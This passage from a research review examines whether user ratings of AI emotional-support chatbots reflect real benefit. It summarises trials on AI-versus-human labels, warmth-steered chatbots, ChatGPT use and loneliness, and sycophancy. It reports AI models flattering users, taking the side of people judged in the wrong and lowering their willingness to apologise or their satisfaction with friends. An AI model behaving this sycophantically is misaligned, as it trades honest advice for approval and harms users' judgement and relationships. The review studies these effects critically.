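Only one group had a conversation, which could explain much of the gap in ratings. It may also explain part of the difference in distress, so the trial doesn't show how much of the fall in distress came from the method. Menzel and colleagues propose comparing *overit* with a chatbot that offers support without challenging beliefs. If users liked both equally but recovered faster with *overit*, that would mean the method works and that users' ratings didn't reflect its benefit.

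### Ratings beside outcomes

Researchers can't yet average the relationship between ratings and outcomes across chatbot trials. Gong and colleagues reviewed trials of CBT chatbots and found that satisfaction ratings were generally favourable, but researchers had measured satisfaction in too many different ways to combine the results.

In the table, ratings and outcomes agree in all three trials that collected ratings from both a treatment group and a control group. This is some evidence that ratings can be useful when researchers compare randomized groups. A company that surveys only its own users cannot make that comparison.

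| Trial | Control | User ratings | Symptoms or well-being | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o | Chat about hobbies | No detectable difference | Slightly worse at once, no difference after 2–3 weeks | Yes, at follow-up |
| Kuta and colleagues, ChatMind | ChatGPT; questionnaires only | No satisfaction ratings reported | No difference from ChatGPT; less depression than with questionnaires on one of two scales | Unknown |
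| So and colleagues, CBT course with AI | Same course without AI; waiting list | About 21 out of 32 for both courses | No significant difference between any groups | Yes, between the two courses |
| Lumen pilot | Waiting list | No comparable ratings from the waiting list | Less depression and anxiety | Unknown |
| Menzel and colleagues, *overit* | Questionnaires only | 7.92 against 5.80 out of 10 | Less distress after a week, with a smaller advantage after a month | Yes, but the groups rated different things |

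## Experiments on expectation and belief about the source

Someone who hoped for a chatbot but got questionnaires has both less support and lower expectations. Researchers can separate the effects of support and expectations by giving people the same support but describing it differently. These descriptions often change how people rate the support, but in a nine-week treatment trial, they had no detectable effect on patients' symptoms.

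### True and false labels on therapy feedback

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, randomly assigned 263 adults with the disorder to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course, which included exercises in facing feared situations. Four of these groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week. For two groups the feedback came from human therapists, and for the other two it came from an OpenAI model. In each pair, the researchers told one group the true source of its feedback and told the other that it came from the opposite source. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

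A psychologist read every AI message before it went out but never changed one. Participants had consented beforehand to possibly being misled. When the researchers offered afterwards to reveal the truth, only about 20% wanted to know.

Applicants to the trial expected less from AI feedback than from human feedback. Before the trial, they rated how credible the treatment seemed twice, first imagining that a human would write the feedback and then that an AI would. The average rating was 35.0 for the human and 30.0 for the AI, and 74% of applicants found the human more credible.

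The researchers measured social anxiety with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, and participants scored about 40 at the start. The table shows the differences after nine weeks.

| Comparison | Average difference in anxiety | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Course or waiting list | 13.6 points lower with the course | 9.3 to 18.0 lower |
| AI or human feedback | 1.2 points higher with AI | 3.6 lower to 5.9 higher |
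| AI label or human label | 0.7 points lower with the AI label | 5.5 lower to 4.1 higher |
| Feedback or no feedback | 1.0 point higher with feedback | 4.7 lower to 6.6 higher |

The course did much better than waiting (effect size 1.23), but no other difference was significant. Ratings of therapeutic alliance did not differ detectably by true author or by label. The AI label should have lowered these ratings if they only reflected people's expectations.

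Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which patients with the same disorder took the antidepressant escitalopram. Those who were told it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

### What the trial could have missed

The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early, and only about half of the participants provided data at the end. The confidence interval for the label implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect would have to be about 2.8 times that size, or nearly 7 points, which is half the benefit of the whole course. If the human label had lowered anxiety by three points, the trial would have missed it about three times out of four.

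For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that AI feedback is as good as a therapist's. Hlynsson and colleagues needed to rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points to call it no worse, but they couldn't. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI in the past three years, which makes an independent replication more valuable.

Many participants doubted the labels. At the end, they rated whether they thought an AI or a human had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). The average was 46.5 with the human label and 26.5 with the AI label. People who got AI feedback falsely labeled as human averaged 34.8. So the trial mostly compared people who suspected an AI with people who weren't sure, and a more convincing label might have had a larger effect.

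The label may also have had little effect because the feedback itself made little difference. The group without feedback did about as well, although only 20 of its 44 members provided final data. All the course groups had the same nine CBT modules, whereas someone who turns to ChatGPT for support has only the conversation, so their beliefs about it may matter more.

The trial also offers a weak test of whether alliance ratings reflect more than gratitude for having improved. A stronger alliance in one phase of treatment predicted slightly lower anxiety in the next, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance later. This suggests that alliance ratings carry some information about future improvement. But the analysis included only 86 people, and Hlynsson and colleagues say that the result would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

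### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told some participants that a mental health chatbot cared about their well-being, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to manipulate them. According to Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. Half of each group used GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

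Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher.

Part of this difference may have come from the conversations themselves. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly in turn, and the gap in tone grew as the conversation went on. So a user with high hopes may have a better conversation and also view it more favorably. The effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, and today's chatbots respond to a user's tone much better than either.

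A later experiment separated ratings from performance more cleanly, although it used work tasks rather than emotional support. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and described it accurately, or as better or worse than it was. Each person then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. People given the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model than those given the unflattering one, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close. However, the quality of their work depended only on which model they used.

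How much people changed their minds about the model was also unrelated to the quality of their work, but it was related to their own ratings of whether the model had met their expectations. In emotional support, users have no image or message to compare with a target, so they probably have even less evidence that could correct their first impression.

### How an AI label changes feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak separately varied who wrote a supportive message and who the recipient thought had written it. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* reports that people felt more heard after a message from an AI than after one from an untrained human, but less heard if they believed an AI had written it. The two effects were about the same size, so a correctly labelled AI message did about as well as a correctly labelled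 human one.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect of the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Those who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and felt more positive and less negative emotion. If they suspected that the human had used AI, they found it less supportive. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI created more closeness than human partners in emotional exchanges, but only when it was labeled as human.

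Labeling replies as AI-written doesn't always cancel AI's advantage in ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside judges preferred the AI's replies even when they knew which ones were the AI's. However, they were rating support meant for somebody else, and may have cared less than the recipients would about whether anyone had really sympathized.

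Chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI, so the AI label could make their reports less favourable than the replies deserve. But USC Marshall also reports that the label's negative effect was smaller among people with a positive view of AI, who are more likely to use a chatbot.

### People who choose AI

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The analysis covered 944 people.

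Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy or enjoyment, but those who got it were somewhat more satisfied, so the AI's advantage was not limited entirely to people who had chosen it.

The AI's replies don't seem to explain the difference. A language model scored how empathic the AI had been, and the scores showed no difference between people who had wanted the AI and people who hadn't.

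It is also unclear whether getting their choice affected people's ratings. People who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had chosen to. A simpler explanation is that people who choose AI like talking to AI. Before the conversation, they expected it to judge them less than a human would, keep their secrets better and give better advice.

This is a problem for surveys of chatbot users, most of whom chose to use one. Their answers may describe their own experience accurately, but people who would rather talk to a person will probably be less enthusiastic. A health service therefore can't use the approval of nine in ten young Americans who had sought advice from AI to predict how its patients would rate a chatbot offered in place of a therapist. Some users in those surveys may also have wanted to talk to a person but found nobody available. Researchers could ask users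 which they would have preferred and report the two groups separately.

### How use changes later preferences

Shi and colleagues asked participants after the conversation whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had first chosen a human and among those who had first chosen AI.

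Most of the gap between the two groups came from a change among the people assigned to a human. The share of them choosing AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. They had found talking to a human stranger less daunting than they had feared, and they rated humans as much less judgemental afterwards than before. Among the people assigned to an AI, about 68% had chosen AI at the outset, and their overall preference hardly moved.

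A longer study, run with OpenAI, did find a clear shift towards AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the 981 who kept to the programme and completed the surveys. In the personal group, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Neither figure changed much in the impersonal group.

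These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whom people turned to in their daily lives. If people act on these preferences, a survey taken after a year of use will include some whose preference for AI developed partly through using it. That preference, though real, would not show that AI had helped them more than a person would have.

### Why a convincing sham chatbot is hard to build

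A placebo pill is a good control because it can look exactly like the drug but lack its active ingredient. It is hard to design an equivalent control for a chatbot because nobody knows which part of the chatbot to remove.

Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, describe a planned review of the controls that researchers have used so far. They note that a fair control may have to match the chatbot's appearance, its interactivity, and the time and attention it involves. A dull control makes the chatbot look better than it is, while controls that "inadvertently contain active elements" can hide a benefit.

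To test a chatbot's CBT advice, researchers could compare it with a sham that only ever replies "Tell me more", but users would soon notice that the sham understood nothing and would expect little from it. A sham that listened, remembered and answered sensibly would be more convincing, but it would also give people company and a chance to put their worries into words, which may be much of what helps. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes earlier research in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

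The Japanese CBT course described earlier could use a character with stock replies as its control because both versions included the videos and exercises. A trial of a chatbot that offers only conversation has no equivalent material to keep constant.

Researchers can instead use conversation about an impersonal topic as the placebo, as in the trial that used chats about hobbies. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the 28-day study, argues that this is a better placebo than open-ended conversation, in which people could also discuss personal matters.

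Telling people to expect less does not reliably remove the effect of expectation. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they thought an AI was helping them, even though the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. In a trial with a sham group, researchers can at least ask both groups after the first session how much they expect to improve. If the sham group expects less improvement, expectation alone could explain a difference in results.

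### If expectation relieves distress

Relief that comes from trusting a chatbot is real, even if the chatbot's advice did not contribute to it. Feeling better is a large part of recovering from sadness or loneliness. Human therapists also give people hope, which is a good reason to see one.

A false belief about the source of support can still help the person who holds it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that users may find it easier to feel understood, loved or less alone if they think a chatbot has feelings. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies really felt better when they thought a human had written to them. It would be a mistake to dismiss a chatbot just because its benefits come from expectation.

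But this argument applies only to relief that the chatbot caused. Researchers need a comparison group to show that expectation relieved distress, just as they do to show that advice relieved it.

Relief that depends on a belief may also end when the belief does. A man who feels cared for by a chatbot may feel worse than before if he decides that it never cared. Shi and colleagues collected their ratings right after a five-minute conversation, so the ratings can't show whether trust in a chatbot keeps anyone well for months.

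If hope produces most of the benefit, a source of hope that takes less of therapists' time might work as well. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an estimate that therapists spend about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient, or three hours over a nine-week course. Their trial did not detect a benefit from feedback, but it could not rule one out.

Some of the effects of belief also depend on deceiving people. A company would have to pass its chatbot off as human to get the extra closeness that Kleinert and colleagues observed. It could raise ratings more subtly by describing the chatbot as caring, but Zewe reports that Pataranutaporn and colleagues warned such descriptions could lead people to trust a chatbot too much and follow bad advice. Participants in the Swedish trial had at least agreed that the researchers might mislead them.

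Relief from a chatbot can also take the place of better support. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* cites research in which some people whose companion chatbot met their social needs became less motivated to see other people. The chatbot may not replace any other support for someone who has nobody else to talk to. But a woman who feels well enough after a week of chatting to cancel her first therapy appointment may lose more than she gained, and she could still truthfully say that the chatbot made her feel better.

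## Experiments that change how the AI behaves

People rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side, but they also become less willing to make up after a quarrel and, over a few weeks, less satisfied with their contact with other people. Users like a chatbot more when it is made warmer, but they don't find it more helpful, and their mental health doesn't improve.

These results come from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI. Companies can test products in much the same way, by giving two versions to different users and keeping the one with better ratings. The trials with active controls gave some reason to trust such comparisons, because ratings and outcomes agreed in all three trials that collected ratings from both groups. The experiments on warmth and flattery are a harder test of whether ratings match outcomes, since people may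 enjoy warmth and flattery without benefiting from them.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make Meta's language model Llama 3.1 more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and steering adds a fixed pattern to those numbers while the model writes. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by degrees by adding more or less of the pattern, or by subtracting it.

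The researchers made five versions of the AI. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and talked as if it cared about getting closer to the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal. In simulated conversations, users who asked a strongly steered model to change its manner had little success. Models that had only been given written instructions to be warm or cold changed much more easily when asked.

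In the main trial, 2,028 adults who broadly matched the UK population signed up to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy. They also varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, but this had no detectable effect on ratings or mental health. About nine in ten of those who started talking to the AI stayed to the end. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

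### Liking fell while attachment grew

In the first conversation, people found the two warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the two colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warmer versions and partly because they grew to like the colder ones. Averaged over the month, people rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. The moderately warm version did best, and people liked the warmest one less.

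Attachment moved in the opposite direction. At the end of each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they were sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Separation distress averaged 6.0 points higher with the warmer versions. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

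These participants felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. That makes their growing attachment harder to see as a good sign, because in a friendship the two people often come to understand each other better while the early excitement fades.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the AI was about to be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to it or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study. The rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between the warmer and colder versions, since a surprising number of people also said goodbye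 to the coldest one.

### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in individual participants. They estimated whether each person's liking, measured by how engaging and likeable they found the AI, and wanting, measured by separation distress, had risen or fallen over the month. The largest group, 45.2%, came to both like and want the AI more. But 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence.

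They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one extra person will show this pattern. That difference of 4.3 percentage points, together with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, implies that about 25% of people with a warmer version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a colder one. The difference was larger, at one extra person in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version and people who debated policy with a colder one.

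So most of the people who wanted a warm chatbot more while liking it less would probably have done the same with a cold one. The categories are also loose, because they depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so a slight change counts as much as a large one. Someone who is sad that a month of paid conversations is ending may simply have enjoyed the routine. The test was one-sided, which made a significant result easier to reach.

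Participants' plans are better evidence that warmth increases wanting. After a month, people who had used a warmer version rated themselves 5.8 points out of 100 more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. A single session with a warmer version had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

### A better mood but no better health

Right after a conversation, people felt about 2.5 points more positive with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, and this advantage also shrank over the month. Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

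On emotional health, the warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval rules out an average benefit large enough for most people to notice. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

At the end, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Many who had used a warmer version could honestly have said in a survey that they liked the AI, felt better after talking to it and wanted to talk to it again. The company that made it could not have learned from these answers that a colder version would have left them just as healthy.

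The result may not hold for every user or every model. The participants were members of the public, and warmth might do more for people who are lonely or in distress. Llama 3.1 was much smaller than the leading models of the time, and the researchers had not trained it to give therapy.

### Where the ratings were right

The same trial also provides some of the best evidence in favour of helpfulness reports. Ratings of how helpful the AI was matched what happened to people's emotional health, unlike ratings of how likeable or engaging it was. The table shows the differences between randomly assigned groups.

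| Measure | Warmer compared with colder versions | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0 to 100) | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable (0 to 100) | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful (0 to 100) | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

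Warmth made the AI more likeable, but it didn't make it seem more helpful or improve health. People rated emotional conversations as less helpful than political ones, and those who had them ended the month in slightly worse emotional health. A company that asked only how much people liked the AI would have favoured warmth and emotional topics, though the helpfulness ratings supported neither.

A month of ratings was also more informative than a rating of the first conversation. In the first session, people rated emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than political ones. But their helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations then fell by about 0.3 points per session relative to political ones.

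This agreement is weak evidence that helpfulness ratings track emotional health. Someone who calls a debate about housing policy helpful probably means that she learned something about housing, so the ratings may have matched emotional health by coincidence. The difference in emotional health was also tiny, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to −0.01.

It is also unclear whether the emotional conversations did any harm. People who had them for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, while those who debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time from something more beneficial. This comparison is between two studies with different participants, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within the trial. But it fits Luettgau and colleagues' finding that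 discussing a personal problem with an AI left people no better off than discussing a hobby.

### ChatGPT by text and by voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people talk to a chatbot affects their loneliness. This is the 28-day ChatGPT study described earlier, in which personal conversations increased people's preference for AI. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Combined with the three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), this made nine conditions.

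The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble in a person's life. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare ways of using it but could not show whether using it was better than not using it.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) reported that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for longer each day. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. The differences between conditions were very small. For example, personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4 compared with a free choice of topic, or about 0.04 standard deviations.

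The abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the experimental conditions had no significant effects. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that voice reduces loneliness, or that personal conversations increase it, is relying on the earlier analysis.

That analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, even though the version they were given affected how long they used it, which may explain some of the differences. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was an unusually keen user, while someone who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes was typical. These two people may have differed in other ways from the start, so comparing them partly undoes the random assignment.

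### People who used ChatGPT more

Fang and colleagues found that, across all experimental conditions, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, had less contact with other people and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it. So people with a favourable view of the chatbot were not necessarily doing well.

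These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* argues that people who were already lonely or distressed may simply have used ChatGPT more. The commentary also says that the researchers should have analysed the change in loneliness instead of its final level. That would make less difference than it suggests. The analysis already took account of how lonely people were at the start, using an equation of the form

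final loneliness = a + b × initial loneliness + c × use.

Subtracting initial loneliness from both sides gives

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × initial loneliness + c × use.

The number c, which links use to loneliness, is the same in both. So heavier users ended up lonelier than lighter users who had started with similar scores.

This still doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonelier. A breakup in the second week might have made a woman lonelier and led her to talk to ChatGPT more, and her answers from before the breakup could not have predicted either change. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot more or less, as the commentary recommends.

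The commentary instead emphasizes that participants were, on average, slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the beginning. But Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain the improvement. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

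### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy, or affirming users whether or not they deserve it, is common in AI systems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

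The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 US adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI in a live eight-turn chat. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that endorsed what they had done or one that did not. Afterwards, they rated their own behaviour and the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

Those who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing how they behaved. But they rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 0.61 points more likely to say they would return to it with a similar problem.

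In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In one of them, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. People rated a reply more highly when they thought a human had written it, but flattery influenced them about as much either way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) earlier reported the live chat and the other imagined-conflict experiment in a preprint with the same title, and the published results are very similar.

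A letter-writing task gave some evidence about behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received unflattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

Users can't correct for flattery they don't notice. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who thinks she got an impartial opinion has good reason to rate it highly and not to apologise.

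### Whether less willingness to apologise is a harm

In the imagined conflicts, most forum readers thought the person had behaved badly, so an answer that made an apology less likely was probably bad advice. The live chats are harder to judge because nobody outside the conversation had decided who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. For example, a woman who keeps apologising to a partner who mistreats her might be better off with an AI that tells her she did nothing wrong.

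Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of what users had done with one that disapproved, but they didn't include a neutral version. The difference in ratings could therefore mean that people reward flattery, punish criticism, or both. Likewise, flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

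Participants said what they intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether they later made up with the other person, and did not measure depression or anxiety. The experiments do show that users can prefer the version of an AI that gives them worse advice, at least in the imagined cases where the advice can be judged against the forum's verdict. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the flattering one.

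### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version of the AI, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to affirm users by default, the researchers used a second AI process to remove any affirming language from the first one's replies.

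In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. One group talked to an affirming AI, one to a neutral AI, and one to a challenging AI that questioned their views. The fourth had no AI. Each person with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Users discussed something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so automatic agreement could do some damage.

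Participants found conversations with the affirming AI more helpful than those with either of the other versions. They also felt better afterwards, felt more understood and were more inclined to follow its advice. Yet people who had used the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real social contact than people who had used the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (effect size 0.20). The two groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people.

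Ibrahim's team thinks that friends and family compared less favorably with the affirming AI than with the neutral one. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. For those who used the affirming AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical model, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the two groups. This doesn't prove that the narrower gap caused the difference in satisfaction, because the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt.

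A shorter experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports the explanation. After discussing a personal situation with an AI once, 592 people thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the affirming AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort (effect size 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (0.26). That feeling could be a relief for someone who goes over the same worry every evening, but it could also stop her from telling a friend who would have given better advice.

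### What the three-week study leaves open

The finding about social satisfaction needs replication. The researchers had planned to measure it but treated it as exploratory. The affirming and neutral groups did not differ significantly in two of the study's main outcomes, how understood people felt by others and intellectual humility, or in emotional well-being. When a study measures this many things, one may differ by chance.

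Another main outcome did change. People usually preferred to take personal problems to those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the affirming AI than with the neutral one.

The published comparison for social satisfaction is between the affirming AI and the neutral AI, and doesn't include the group that had no AI. Affirmation may therefore have lowered satisfaction, or conversations with the neutral AI may have raised it. Either way, the difference is the same for someone choosing between the two versions, but it doesn't show that people who use an affirming chatbot are less satisfied with their friends than they would be without any chatbot.

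In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for five days. The AI either had information about them from a survey, remembered their earlier conversations or had no personal information. In all three groups, participants found the AI more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the days passed. The researchers also report that people whose AI remembered earlier conversations or had no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose AI had the survey information did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts.

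This trial had no group without AI, so something other than the conversations may have changed people's comfort with human advice. It does show that a trend in ratings can be misleading, because usefulness ratings for the version without personal information rose over the five days even though that version did not change.

### Why affirmation raised helpfulness ratings when warmth did not

Warmth mostly affects how a chatbot talks, while affirmation changes what it tells the user. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and affirmation separately. Affirming answers got higher ratings for quality, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on those ratings or on people's willingness to apologise. Similarly, people liked the steered chatbot more when it was warm but did not find it more helpful.

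Tone and content can't be the whole explanation, because steering changed both. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. The trial used less extreme settings, but its warmer versions were probably more sycophantic too, and participants still didn't rate them as more helpful.

The steered model may have had fewer chances to flatter participants. Half of them debated policy with an AI instructed to argue for one side, so it could not simply agree with everyone. The others chose from general topics such as health and careers. In the three-week study of affirmation, users instead had a questionable decision to defend, so the AI's approval would have stood out.

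People may also have meant different things by "helpful". In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the kinds of support they had received. The affirming AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (effect size 0.54) and for making people feel valued and capable (0.73), but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives (0.07). When 500 other people tried all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely than the rest to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

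So users seem able to tell that flattery has not given them better advice when they are asked about the advice itself. When they are asked more generally whether the conversation helped, they can count feeling understood as help, which it may be. They are likely to feel less of this in a policy debate, where "helpful" is more likely to mean "informative".

This explanation is still a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways. Researchers could test it by varying warmth and affirmation separately for several weeks and asking users both how good the advice was and how the conversation made them feel. If affirmation raised only the second rating, a company could learn more from its users by asking about the quality of the advice.

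### How large the effects are

All of these effects are modest. In the live chats, flattery raised ratings of quality by about 8% of the scale's full range and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about the same share. Three weeks with the affirming AI lowered social satisfaction by about 3% of its scale's range. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the affirming group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if affirmation made no difference.

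Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is reasonable if the effects last, but three weeks is too short to tell. The effects could grow over a year, or fade as people get used to being agreed with, much as they tired of the warm chatbot. The researchers found no sign that people with weaker social ties were affected more, so the averages don't seem to hide a large effect on isolated people. A study of the general public could still miss serious harm to a small number of people in crisis.

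A small preference for flattery can be enough to influence which version a company chooses. The confidence interval for quality ratings in the live chats implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference of 0.46 points is an effect size of about 0.33. By the formula given earlier, a company would need roughly

16 / 0.33² ≈ 150

ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that users prefer the flattering one. A large company could collect those within minutes. To detect that the same version makes people less willing to apologise, it would need about 240 answers for each version, and it would first have to think of asking about apologies.

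## Engagement, ratings and conversation records

In a trial published in January 2026, people spent nearly four times as long on an AI therapy app as others spent on a digital workbook, but their anxiety and depression fell no further. Companies that run chatbots usually see usage and ratings, both of which can rise without anyone getting better, rather than changes in users' symptoms.

### Why companies watch use and ratings

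Companies can collect usage data and ratings quickly and cheaply. When OpenAI tests a new model on a small share of its users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use the product, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To collect PHQ-9 scores, it would have to ask people to fill in the questionnaire.

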